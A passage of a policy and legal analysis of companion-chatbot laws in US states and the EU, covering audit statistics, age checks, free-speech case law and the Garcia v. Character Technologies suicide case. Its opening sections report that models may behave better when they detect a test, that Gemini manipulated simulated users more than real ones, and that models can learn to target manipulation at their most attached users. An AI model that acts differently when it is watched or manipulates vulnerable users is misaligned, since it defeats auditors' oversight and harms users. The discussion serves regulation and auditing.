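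Long conversations are harder to grade than single replies. "You're the only one I can talk to" may be harmless in a story and worrying after six weeks of nightly chats, and a grader that sees one reply at a time cannot tell which it is. Poonsiriwong and colleagues mention newer work, such as ImpactBench, that uses simulated users over many turns. Simulation makes such tests affordable, but simulated users behave differently from real ones. In the DeepMind study, Gemini used more manipulative tactics with simulated people than with real participants. A regulator could use simulations to find problems, then check samples of real conversations to see how common those problems are.

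A model may also behave better when it detects a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A language model needs no such software, because it may infer from an artificial prompt that it is being tested. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5's responses sometimes included remarks about being tested, once during a check for political sycophancy. An auditor can make tests less obvious by basing them on real conversations. Comparing the results with a sample of ordinary use would also help, since a companion that never pleads in tests may still plead often with customers, which is the behaviour that matters. Such sampling would have to protect users' privacy.

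### A worked example with assumed figures

Even a good grader makes many mistakes when the behaviour it looks for is rare. Suppose an assistant sends one million replies to children, and 0.5% of them are flattering in a way that the law forbids. The operator runs every reply through a grader that catches 95% of those replies and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. These figures are illustrative assumptions.

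| | Flattering replies | Harmless replies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter flags them | 4,750 | 19,900 | 24,650 |
| Filter lets them through | 250 | 975,100 | 975,350 |
| Total | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

The filter cuts flattery by 95%, but about four in five of the replies it flags are harmless. If the operator automatically rewrites every flagged reply, 19,900 acceptable replies will change, and many of them will probably be a tutor's ordinary praise for a correct answer. If the operator has people check the flags first, they must read 24,650 replies.

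An operator with these results would have a good defence under a duty to take reasonable measures, but under New York's wording each of the remaining 250 replies could be a violation. The maximum civil penalty is $25,000 per violation, so an operator that had removed nearly all the flattery could still owe up to $6.25 million if a court counted every reply separately. A stricter filter would catch more of the 250 but would usually flag more harmless replies too.

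An auditor could check the result without reading all million replies. If the auditor draws 3,000 at random and finds no violations, the true rate is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. This is because if one reply in 1,000 were a violation, the chance of drawing 3,000 replies without finding one would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. Dividing three by the sample size gives approximately the same limit, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

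Under a limit of 0.1%, a child who receives 1,000 replies in a month could still have a 63% chance of seeing at least one violation. The filtered product in the example has a lower violation rate, 0.025%, but an audit that sampled 3,000 replies and allowed no failures would still fail it slightly more than half the time. A fairer rule would draw a larger sample and allow a few failures.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every violation. If the auditor's grader misses half of them, a clean sample shows only that the rate is below about 0.2%. If the grader wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, it will flag about 60 of the 3,000, and someone will have to check those before counting them as violations.

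Averages can hide a problem that affects few people. Suppose a companion pleads in one of every 100 replies to its most attached 2% of users, and never pleads with anyone else. Its overall rate is 0.02%, and a random sample of 3,000 replies would contain no pleas more than half the time. Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed with simulated users that a model can learn this kind of targeting. The auditor should therefore draw a separate sample of the same size from the heaviest users, which would contain about 30 pleas on average if the companion was targeting them.

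### Who could supply the missing detail

A legislature should itself settle the missing details that involve values, such as whether a chatbot may warn a child about peanuts and whether one bad reply in 10,000 is acceptable. Engineers can measure how often bad replies occur, but they have no special expertise in how much flattery a society should tolerate. Legislatures are poorly suited to writing test prompts, however, because the prompts would be public and out of date by the time the bill passed.

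A regulator can revise its rules more quickly. New York's attorney general may issue whatever rules are necessary to carry out S9051B, and could use them to define a session or give examples of permitted encouragement. A rule might not be able to excuse occasional violations, because the statute includes the words "at any point". The attorney general could instead announce that the office will pursue only repeated failures, though a successor could withdraw that promise. Colorado's attorney general invited comments before writing the August draft on testing, so outsiders could raise hard cases before the state had settled on any wording. FPF (2026) responded in July.

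Technical standards bodies could specify how to draw a sample, how to validate a grader and how many people should label the examples. A shared method would be particularly useful in the United States. Gluck and Fryc (2026) point out in *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* that states define "chatbot" so differently that similar products may face different requirements. With a shared method, an operator could run one set of tests and report the results to several states, even if each state set its own limit.

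The existing standards mostly deal with how a company manages AI. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for a company's AI management system. ISO/IEC 42005, from 2025, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system affects people. IEEE, an engineers' association, published IEEE 7014 in 2024 on systems that recognise or simulate emotion, and has started a related project on general-purpose AI that acts as a user's partner. This work is the closest to companion chatbots, but IEEE 7014 covers ethical design practices and sets no maximum rate for guilt trips, so an operator could follow all three published standards and still not know whether its chatbot pleads with users too often.

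The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been writing technical standards to support the AI Act, and missed their original 2025 deadline. The Commission asked them for standards on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, but not on the act's ban on manipulation. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 is more relevant to manipulation, because developers of the most powerful general-purpose models who follow it must assess the risk of harmful manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues note that the code, like the act, defines such manipulation mainly by harmful outcomes. The code therefore does little to help an operator decide whether a particular farewell is acceptable.

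A standards body writing a standard for chatbots could borrow much of the arithmetic from ISO's 2859 series, which sets how many items factory inspectors should check in a batch and how many defects they should allow. The larger task would be to assemble thousands of conversations labelled by people, including hard cases such as "I'm proud of you for telling me that", and to keep some of them secret so that neither operators nor their graders could learn the answers in advance.

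## Whether to protect children only or every user

In the United States, rules against emotional manipulation by AI companions usually protect only minors. Of the twelve AI companion laws that Tobey and colleagues compared, ten add duties towards minors, which generally include taking reasonable measures against emotional manipulation. Adults mostly get a notice that they are talking to software and a referral to crisis services if they mention suicide. The main European prohibitions protect users of every age, although the proposed EU KIDS Act would add rules for minors.

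| Law | Users it protects from manipulation | What the operator must do about age |
|---|---|---|
| New York, S9051B | Minors, and anyone whose age the operator has not checked | Check age before offering restricted features |
| California, SB 1119 | Children | Determine users' ages, or give everyone most of the protections |
| Colorado, HB 26-1263 | Minors | Estimate every user's age |
| Georgia, SB 540 | Minors | Check age before offering features that may produce sexual content |
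| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Everyone | Nothing |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | All consumers | Nothing |
| EU Digital Fairness Act (proposed), Article 10 | All consumers | Nothing |

### The case for stopping at 18

Children's judgement is still developing, and American law already treats them differently for this reason, for example by letting them back out of most contracts. A 13-year-old has met few people who use guilt to get their way, so she is less likely than an adult to recognise the tactic when an AI companion says it will be lonely without her.

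Adults have a stronger claim than children to choose for themselves. A 40-year-old man may understand that an AI companion feels nothing and still enjoy hearing that it missed him, much as people enjoy a sad film about fictional characters. If the state banned such messages, it would override a private taste that harms nobody else.

Laws for children also attract support from both parties. Colorado's had three Democratic sponsors and one Republican, according to Healthier Colorado's *Governor Polis Signs Bill to Protect Users* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) records final votes of 42 to 22 in the House and 24 to 11 in the Senate. Georgia's law was sponsored by the Republican majority leader of the state Senate, according to the Georgia Senate's *Majority Leader Jason Anavitarte Applauds Signing of SB 540*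 (2026). This support gives a legislator who wants some protection in force soon a reason to start with children, though it doesn't show that a law for adults would fail.

### The case for covering adults

Manipulation interferes with the choices that the argument from freedom defends, which weakens that argument. A woman who picks an affectionate companion has not agreed to let it talk her out of going to bed, and nobody can choose to receive a hidden advertisement. Adults are also susceptible to manipulation. In the experiments by De Freitas and his co-authors, the people who stayed online out of politeness were all adults.

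Age is also a crude guide to who needs protection. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that exhaustion, loneliness, distress or money trouble can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure, and that companies infer these weaknesses from people's behaviour. A sociable 17-year-old may be harder to manipulate than a 45-year-old who received a cancer diagnosis last week. In its *Public consultation* response, the Finnish Competition and Consumer Authority accepts that all consumers may sometimes be vulnerable, but adds that groups such as children and the elderly may need targeted protection.

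#### How the Digital Fairness Act defines vulnerability

European consumer law normally judges a practice by its effect on an average consumer, whom the legal scholar Catalina Goanta describes as reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. Few people meet that standard late at night. When a practice targets particularly vulnerable people, authorities can judge it by its effect on them instead.

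The 2005 directive ties vulnerability to infirmity, age or credulity. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Digital Fairness Act would add to this list "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". The phrase comes from the directive's existing rules on aggressive practices, so courts would have existing law to draw on. Sibony and colleagues think the addition would usefully clarify that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances as well as from belonging to a category.

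A recent death or a serious illness would probably qualify. Ordinary loneliness might not, because a company could argue that millions of lonely people make sensible decisions every day. Domínguez de Olazábal complains that under the new test, being vulnerable "is no longer enough". The AI Act's separate ban on exploiting vulnerabilities would not fill the gap, since it covers only age, disability and a person's social or economic situation, a phrase that describes poverty better than grief.

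The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2026), a think tank with corporate members, considers new rules on vulnerability unnecessary. It points out that EU data protection law already gives extra protection to children and to sensitive data. That law limits how an operator may use information about a user's illness, but it does not clearly stop an AI companion from pleading with her.

### A widow who wants an affectionate companion

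Suppose a 58-year-old woman lost her husband in the spring. She knows that AI companions are software, and she wants one that is affectionate, remembers his name and asks in the morning how she slept.

A rule that covers only minors lets a grieving adult use an AI companion once she has proved her age, but it gives her no protection. New York's law does not forbid the companion from telling her that it can't bear to lose her too, although the line works because she is grieving.

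Extending New York's list to adults would stop the companion's midnight plea, but also its affection, because a chatbot may not suggest that it has human emotions. The companion could not even use her husband's name the next day. That is a lot to lose for a modest benefit. Kirk and colleagues found no detectable harm to wellbeing from friendlier chatbots, although their trial was not about bereaved people, who might react more strongly.

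Under the Digital Fairness Act's general ban, an authority could treat the plea and the affection differently. A plea that exploits her husband's death to keep her online or sell her a subscription very likely distorts her decisions, while affection she asked for doesn't obviously do so. The authority could also judge the plea by its effect on grieving people, at least if the operator had advertised the app to them.

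One worry is that operators would then search private messages for signs of grief. The proposal's articles on personalised advertising and pricing expressly state that traders need not process extra personal data to find out who is vulnerable. An operator could also comply with the general ban without knowing anything about the widow, by designing its companion not to plead with any user. Her case therefore supports letting adults choose affectionate companions while protecting both adults and children from pressure to stay.

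### How New York's rule for minors affects adults

A law that protects only minors still affects adults, because operators have to tell the two apart. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026) allows an operator to offer a restricted feature only if the operator has checked the user's age and has no actual knowledge that the user is a minor.

The Business Council called these conflicting standards, since a law that depends on actual knowledge should not require checking everyone's age. The law firm Fox Rothschild also reads the law as effectively requiring age assurance, despite its "actual knowledge" wording. But the two conditions can work together. If a 17-year-old gets past the age check, the knowledge standard protects the operator until the user reveals that he is under 18.

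*New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that operators can also comply by removing the restricted features for all users in New York, without checking anyone's age. The widow would then lose her companion's expressions of affection even if she were willing to prove her age.

The permitted methods come from rules that New York's attorney general wrote for social media feeds. ZwillGen's *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026) explains the three types:

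- **Age estimation** judges a person's likely age from a physical or behavioural trait, using a selfie, a short video or a voice recording.
- **Age inference** relies on verified information other than a stated age, such as account activity or details linked to a validated email address or phone number.
- **Age verification** checks an identity document or an official record.

Those rules take effect on 25 January 2027, more than three weeks after the chatbot law does. Until then, operators must offer at least two reasonable ways to check age that guard against cheating. One must work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the operator. For example, an outside company could inspect a passport and tell the operator only that its holder is over 18. Operators may take a user's word that she is a minor, but not that she is an adult.

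### Actual knowledge and estimation in other states

Most companion laws apply their protections for minors when the operator knows, or has reason to know, that a user is under 18. This standard spares adults an age check, but it gives operators little reason to find out how old their users are. If a user complains about her eighth-grade teacher, for example, the operator will notice the clue to her age only if a person or software is looking for it.

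Colorado requires operators to estimate the age of every user by commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods. The duties towards minors apply once an operator knows that a user is a minor. An earlier text from the Colorado General Assembly expressly treated "reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor as enough.

Colorado and New York differ most when a user's age is uncertain. A New York operator must keep the restrictions on until a check shows that the user is an adult, or until every method it offers has proved inconclusive. A Colorado operator that has made a reasonable estimate and remains unsure can probably leave the restrictions off. Adults therefore face less inconvenience in Colorado, but more children are likely to use the assistant without the restrictions.

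Georgia requires age checks only for features that may generate sexually explicit content. From July 2027, these checks must be commercially reasonable and match the feature's risk, according to PolicyRisk's *Georgia SB 540*. The law's other protections for minors depend on what the operator knows or should have known about the user's age, according to the law firm Orrick. A widow in Georgia could therefore use an affectionate AI companion without showing her face or passport, but so could a 15-year-old who gave no hint of her age.

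### How often age estimates are wrong

New York's rules limit how many minors an age-check method may wrongly classify as adults. The limit is 1% for children aged 8 to 13 and 15% for 17-year-olds, because they are much harder for software to distinguish from 18-year-olds. Accredited outside testers must certify each method every year.

An uncorrected estimate from a photograph would not meet these legal limits. In a 2024 evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, software estimated ages from visa photographs with an average error of about three years. Companies compensate by requiring an estimated age well above 18. The table shows the effect of this margin, assuming that errors average three years, follow a bell curve and are as likely to be too high as too low.

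| Estimated age needed to pass | 17-year-olds who pass | 20-year-olds who fail | 30-year-olds who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 40% | 30% | Under 1% |
| 21 | 14% | 60% | 1% |
| 25 | 2% | 91% | 9% |

On these assumptions, an operator could meet New York's limit for 17-year-olds by setting the threshold at 21, but most 20-year-olds would then fail the age check. They would have to appeal or use another method, which for many would mean showing an identity document.

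New York sets no limit on how many adults an age assurance method may wrongly reject. *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice*, a commentary from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, objects that the lack of a limit encourages operators to choose methods that turn adults away. The rules require testers to measure these errors and operators to hear appeals, but the test reports don't have to be public.

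KGI also wants regulators to test each operator's whole system. Suppose a 17-year-old can try two methods, each of which wrongly passes 15% of people his age. If the errors are independent, his chance of passing at least one is about 28%, even though each method complies on its own. KGI has doubts about a requirement that systems detect 98% of attempts to cheat, because the result depends on which tricks the tester tries.

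### Privacy objections

The technology trade group CCIA asked Georgia's governor to veto SB 540 partly because of its age checks. Its *Veto Request Letter on GA SB 540* (2026) argues that companies holding identity documents or face scans become prime targets for thieves, and that officials enforcing the law could obtain the data too. The first risk is real. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that an attack on a contractor might have exposed identity photographs of about 70,000 users, which the contractor had used to review appeals about age. Appeals protect adults whom age-checking software misjudges, but they can also create the collection of documents that privacy advocates fear.

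The objection is stronger for AI companions than for social media, because an age check could link a user's name to more intimate material than holiday pictures, such as what a widow says about her marriage.

New York requires operators to erase the information they use to check a user's age immediately after the check, unless another law requires them to keep some, and forbids them to use it for anything else. Georgia allows at least 24 hours for deletion. Erased photographs can't be stolen, but users have to trust that the operator really erased them. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025) criticised New York's draft social media rules for treating data as deleted once a company had removed identifying details, because researchers have repeatedly identified people from such data.

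Privacy groups disagree about whether safeguards can make age checks acceptable. EFF rejects mandatory checks, while EPIC thinks operators can check ages while respecting privacy if they collect little data, offer a choice of methods and delete the results. EPIC has defended California's age checks for social media feeds in court.

### One safe default for everyone

EPIC's main proposal would reduce the number of age checks by having operators turn the regulated features off for everyone and check age only when a user asks to turn them on. EPIC was writing about social media feeds, but New York's chatbot law allows the same arrangement, since an operator can give every new user the restricted version. Someone who only wants help with a spreadsheet would never have to prove their age. California's law already gives operators a similar option.

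The default suits features that an informed adult might want. The widow could prove her age once and ask for affection and memory. The default doesn't suit hidden payments or guilt trips at bedtime, which a law could forbid for all users.

Legislators would have to decide whether adults must prove their age or can just change a setting. A setting protects everyone's privacy, but a 12-year-old can change it as easily as an adult can. That risk may be acceptable for a milder feature, such as a chatbot that offers opinions, but probably not for simulated romance.

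Operators would still have a commercial reason to get people to switch the features on. A companion chatbot might hint that it could say how it really feels if the user confirmed her age, which would turn the age check into another way to pressure her. A law could prevent this by requiring operators to keep the option in the settings menu and forbidding the chatbot to mention it unless the user asks.

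## Whether free speech law allows such rules

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging freedom of speech, so a company that objects to a chatbot law can ask a federal judge to block it. European legislators can restrict speech more easily because European courts accept restrictions that are proportionate to a legitimate aim.

American judges first ask whether a law restricts expression at all, as Smith (2026) does in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, writing for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. If the law does, they ask whether it depends on the content of that expression, because the answer determines how strong a justification the state needs. They can also block a law whose wording is too vague to follow.

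### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, gives Garcia's account of the facts, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case early has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true.

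Sewell downloaded Character.AI in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and over. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, one of which asked him to stay faithful to her and ignore other women. Within months he had become withdrawn and left his school basketball team. He also paid $9.99 a month for the premium version. A therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media. His parents then took away his phone. Five days later he found it and asked the character what she would say if he came home to her right now. The character's reply encouraged him, and he took his life moments later.

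The companies replied that the First Amendment barred every claim because the characters' words were speech that users had a right to receive. Precedent favored them. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct When Role Playing Chatbots Allegedly Harm Minors*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, reports that courts have consistently dismissed suits blaming media companies for speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide.

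On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She accepted that the company could defend its users' right to receive speech, much as the Supreme Court had let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of young male customers. But she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". The companies had compared their characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, but she found that they had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech".

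Conway also ruled that the app was a product, but only for claims about its design. Garcia could bring product claims because the app did not check ages, gave users no way to exclude indecent content, and had characters with human mannerisms, but not because of the ideas the characters expressed. This distinction is hard to apply to the mannerisms, because a character's "uhm" is both a design choice and part of what it writes. Conway let Garcia's claim of deceptive trade practices proceed too, since she alleged that characters insisted they were real people and that her son believed it.

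Conway refused to allow an early appeal. Google and Character.AI settled Garcia's case and others in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. No appeals court reviewed the ruling, and no jury decided whether the app's design caused Sewell's death. Other judges don't have to follow Conway's ruling, and her wording left her free to reconsider it later in the case.

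### Whose speech a chatbot's reply would be

Conway relied on a question that Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). In that case, the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media companies moderate posts, and it treated selecting and arranging other people's posts as expression. Barrett agreed that this is expression when an algorithm carries out a person's decision to exclude a message. She was less sure when a company leaves the decision to an AI model, because then perhaps no person has chosen what to say. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second situation.

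A company that claims a companion chatbot's clingy plea as its own expression has to say that it chose the character's personality, which helps a plaintiff prove that the company designed the plea. If the company says that training produced the plea by accident, it weakens its claim to be the speaker. A published document like Anthropic's constitution for Claude would help a company show that it made deliberate choices about what its assistant says.

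Users' rights don't depend on this. A reader can object to a ban on an anonymous pamphlet without knowing who wrote it, and a user could object in the same way if a state forbade chatbots to criticise the governor. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) calls the Garcia ruling a mistake. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, also criticises the ruling, and its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) stresses that people now use AI to communicate, find information and create knowledge. The critics are probably right that courts will protect most chatbot output. Some chatbot laws would still be constitutional, because states may regulate speech if they have a good enough reason.

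### Content, function and the level of scrutiny

How good the reason has to be depends on the kind of rule:

| Kind of rule | What the state has to show |
|---|---|
| Regulates a product or conduct without burdening speech | A rational basis |
| Requires a company to state uncontroversial facts about what it sells | The notice is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome |
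| Burdens speech regardless of its content | The rule serves an important interest and doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary (intermediate scrutiny) |
| Depends on what the speech says | The rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest (strict scrutiny) |

The test for factual notices comes from *Zauderer* (1985), a Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements. Few laws survive strict scrutiny, so a state will usually argue that its rule regulates how a product works, not what the product says.

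California made that argument for its 2024 law on addictive feeds, which stops social media companies from showing minors personalised feeds without a parent's consent. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit left most of the law in force, holding that whether a feed expresses anything depends on the facts of each platform. But it blocked a requirement to hide the number of likes on a post from minors by default, because the requirement singled out particular content. TikTok, Meta and YouTube then challenged the feed rules as applied to their services. In August 2026 the judge refused to block the rules while the case continues (Davila, 2026, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*). *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judge saw a personalised feed as a "mirror" of the user's interests.

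A state could make the same argument about sycophancy. An assistant trained on users' approval also gives people what they seem to want, and its praise need not reflect the views of anyone at the company. The comparison is imperfect because a feed selects posts that other people wrote, while an assistant composes the sentences itself. Courts can also block rules about function. In 2026 a federal judge in Virginia blocked a law that limited children under 16 to an hour a day on social media, which is a bad sign for the time limits in California's Adam's Law.

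Children also have First Amendment rights. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The state had relied on studies that found correlations between such games and aggression, but the court wanted proof that the games caused harm. New York would have similar trouble proving harm to minors, because the best experiments on flattery and emotional warmth in chatbots recruited adults.

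States have had more success with age checks. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to verify ages. It applied intermediate scrutiny because states may keep such material from children, and the burden on adults was incidental. That reasoning supports Georgia's age checks for sexual features more strongly than it supports age checks that keep children from hearing compliments, because children have a right to hear compliments.

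Judge Smith and his colleagues went a little further in March 2026, when they lifted an order against the age-estimation rule in California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, a 2022 law on children's online privacy. They noted that a company could avoid estimating ages by giving every user the protections meant for children. New York's chatbot law gives companies the same option, but its protections restrict what the assistant may write, so an adult who refuses an age check receives less speech. In June the Sixth Circuit upheld an Ohio law restricting minors' use of social media. In *netchoice*, Masnick and Gellis attribute that decision to a moral panic.

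#### How companies challenge a law

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, usually brings facial challenges, which ask a court to block a law for everyone. Under *Moody*, it has to show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. It failed to show this for the design code as a whole, partly because California argued that the code could also apply to ride-hailing and ticketing apps, which mostly don't publish anything.

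A chatbot law is easier to challenge. Nearly every application of New York's flattery clause concerns what an assistant writes, so a challenger would not have to examine the clause's effect on unrelated services such as taxi apps. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) reports that NetChoice sued the state on 13 November, but over warning labels on social media.

A company's delay in suing can also count against it. In September a federal judge refused a request by Elon Musk's company xAI to block Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which produces sexualised images of people. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that he thought the balance of interests weighed heavily in the state's favour. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) criticises him for also holding xAI's delay of almost three months before suing against it. The same could happen to an operator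 that waits too long to ask a court to stop New York's law from taking effect on 1 January.

### When wording is too vague

A law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it invites officials to enforce it arbitrarily. Judges apply this standard more strictly to laws that affect speech, because a company that is unsure what a law forbids will tend to censor too much.

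The design code's ban on dark patterns failed this test in March 2026. Among other things, it barred companies from using dark patterns to lead a child into any action the company had reason to know was "materially detrimental" to the child's health or well-being. The law defined a dark pattern, but the judges could not tell whether the harm included sleep loss, distraction or hurt feelings. They also noted that a company with millions of young users might be liable for one child's reaction. California replied that a company only had to act on what it already knew, but this argument failed because the company still would not know which harms counted.

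Marmor (2026) warns in *Ninth Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling on California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act* that the same terms appear in other states' laws. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* argues that legislators can remove the vague words and keep the ban on manipulation, since the court did not find that the ban burdened speech. Johnson (2026) also sees the rulings as guidance for drafters in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, but she filed a brief supporting California.

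Adam's Law avoids one of these faults because it uses a "reasonable child" standard, so an operator does not have to predict how its most sensitive user will react. New York's flattery clause has no such standard. A law that applies "at any point" in a conversation also has the same problem with isolated incidents as the design code.

### A ban on claiming to be human

A narrow ban on claiming to be human looks the safest of the rules considered here. Whether a user is talking to a person is a fact about the product, and states have long prohibited sellers from lying about what they sell. In Garcia, the court let a deception claim proceed on this basis. Pennsylvania is making a related argument in a suit it filed in May 2026 over "Emilie", a Character.AI character. According to the law firm Dechert, the state alleges that Emilie claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a false licence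 number.

Companies can point out that the First Amendment protects many lies. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have received military medals. But the justices distinguished such boasts from fraud, and when an operator profits from a user's mistake, that looks more like fraud than boasting.

Rules against deception are harder to defend when they cover fiction. A user who asks a chatbot to play a Paris waiter isn't deceived when it claims to have worked at a café for years. New York's ban covers fictional characters and any suggestion of human emotion, so it restricts fiction as well as deception. A rule that requires a chatbot to answer truthfully when a user sincerely asks whether she is talking to a person would be much easier to defend.

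Notices that a chatbot is software should also survive, because they are factual and hard to dispute. Health warnings are legally riskier. In November 2025 a federal judge blocked Colorado's requirement that social media companies tell minors about social media's supposed health effects. *Colo. Federal Judge Grants NetChoice Injunctive Relief In Social Media Law Dispute* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that the judge applied strict scrutiny. California's requirement to warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors falls between a plain fact and a contested opinion. A label on a paid recommendation for running shoes is close to the advertising notices at issue in *Zauderer* and should be the easiest notice to defend.

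### A ban on flattery or personal opinions

New York's clauses on flattery and opinions are the most vulnerable to a free speech challenge. A judge would probably treat them as content-based, because an official has to read what the assistant wrote to decide whether it broke the law. The flattery clause may also discriminate by viewpoint, because it stops an assistant from gushing over a girl's poem but not from calling it bad. Courts are particularly suspicious of such discrimination. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on registering disparaging trademarks because it favoured one side in this way.

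The state's best reply is that an assistant has no opinions. On this view, "I think your poem is wonderful" falsely implies that the product has one, and a company that trained it to write such things to keep children online has made a design choice, like putting unpredictable rewards in a game. The reply is somewhat persuasive when internal tests show that flattery lengthens sessions. But it doesn't explain why the law should stop an assistant from giving an opinion to a child who asks for one, or why the law covers praise that doesn't affect how much children use the product.

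FIRE objected to an earlier New York bill on chatbot liability, arguing that the government may not regulate chatbot speech on the ground that it considers the speech misleading or harmful. That argument is too broad, since consumer law has long punished misleading sales claims, but it applies fairly well to a ban on praise.

A ban on pressing children to stay after they say goodbye would have a better chance of being upheld. It would still restrict speech based on its content, but it would cover only a few sentences, after the child has said she wants to leave. The state could cite experiments showing that the tactic keeps adults online against their wishes, although it would still need evidence about children.

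### A limit on using what a user disclosed

A rule about memory mainly concerns data. California's law on addictive feeds similarly limits how a company may use data about a child to choose what the child sees, and courts have so far let those limits stand. A judge who accepts that comparison might apply only intermediate scrutiny, or none, to New York's twelve-hour limit.

Operators would cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using data on doctors' prescriptions for marketing. The court objected that the law singled out one kind of speaker and message. New York's limit applies whatever the assistant says, which helps the state. But it covers only health information and personal matters, so operators could argue that the limit depends on the subject of the conversation.

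A bigger weakness is that the limit would block useful speech. Under intermediate scrutiny, the state would have to explain why protecting children from attachment requires an assistant to withhold a warning about peanuts from a child who has mentioned her allergy. California's memory rule restricts useful speech less because it has exceptions for safety and education. Precise wording also matters. The March 2026 ruling blocked the design code's limits on data use because "best interests of children" and similar phrases were vague.

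### A duty to assess risk

A duty to count how often a companion chatbot pleads with children looks similar to the safety tests that governments require for cars and medicines. But in 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a part of California's Age-Appropriate Design Code that required companies to report on and reduce the risk that children would encounter harmful content. The court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it forced companies to give opinions on a contested subject and pushed them to censor. The judges left room for duties to measure other kinds of risk.

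Adam's Law falls within the same court's jurisdiction. Its supporters can argue that an operator assesses its own product rather than other people's posts. An operator can answer that a chatbot's product is text, so judging whether a reply might harm a child still means judging its content. The operator's argument is strongest against the duty to predict psychological harm, and weakest against a duty to run specified tests and report the results, because the results are facts.

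Broader duties of care face legal challenges elsewhere. In December 2025 a federal judge blocked an Arkansas law that forbade social media companies to use features they knew could be harmful. Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025) quotes the judge's finding that the law banned "a substantial amount of protected speech". NetChoice sued Vermont in November 2026 over a design code that includes a duty of care (Sugue, *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law*, 2026).

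xAI brought a similar challenge in April 2026 to Colorado's original AI Act. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* describes six constitutional claims, including that developing a model is itself expressive. Mealey's' *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act* adds a claim that the law was vague. Colorado replaced the act the following month, so the courts may never decide whether its duty of care was constitutional. An operator could make both arguments against Colorado's chatbot law, but the attorney general's draft rules would give the state a better answer on vagueness, because they list the behaviours an operator should test for.

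## Whether the required protections work

A rule that survives in court may not help users, even when companies obey it. Some protections, such as reminders, advertising labels, break prompts and on-screen warnings, rely on the user to notice and resist manipulation. Others change the product, for example by removing pleas or flattery, so the user doesn't have to do anything. In experiments so far, changing the product has generally had larger effects, though most of these experiments were short and involved adults.

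### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

New York requires companion apps to remind users at least every three hours that they are talking to software. The idea is that people who remember this will become less attached.

In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had 334 students at German universities spend 15 minutes exchanging answers to personal questions with a partner. Some students believed the partner was a person, and others believed it was an AI. Afterwards, the second group felt less close to their partner, at 3.7 on a nine-point scale against 4.2 for the first. But even the second group's closeness had risen by about a point during the conversation, so labelling the partner as an AI reduced closeness but did not prevent it.

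The label in that experiment changed what the students believed, but companion app users who see a reminder already know that the chatbot isn't human. Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher at Michigan State University, makes this objection in an interview with Higley (2026), *How to signal chatbots aren't human*, and says that several studies have found people becoming strongly attached to chatbots they knew were not human.

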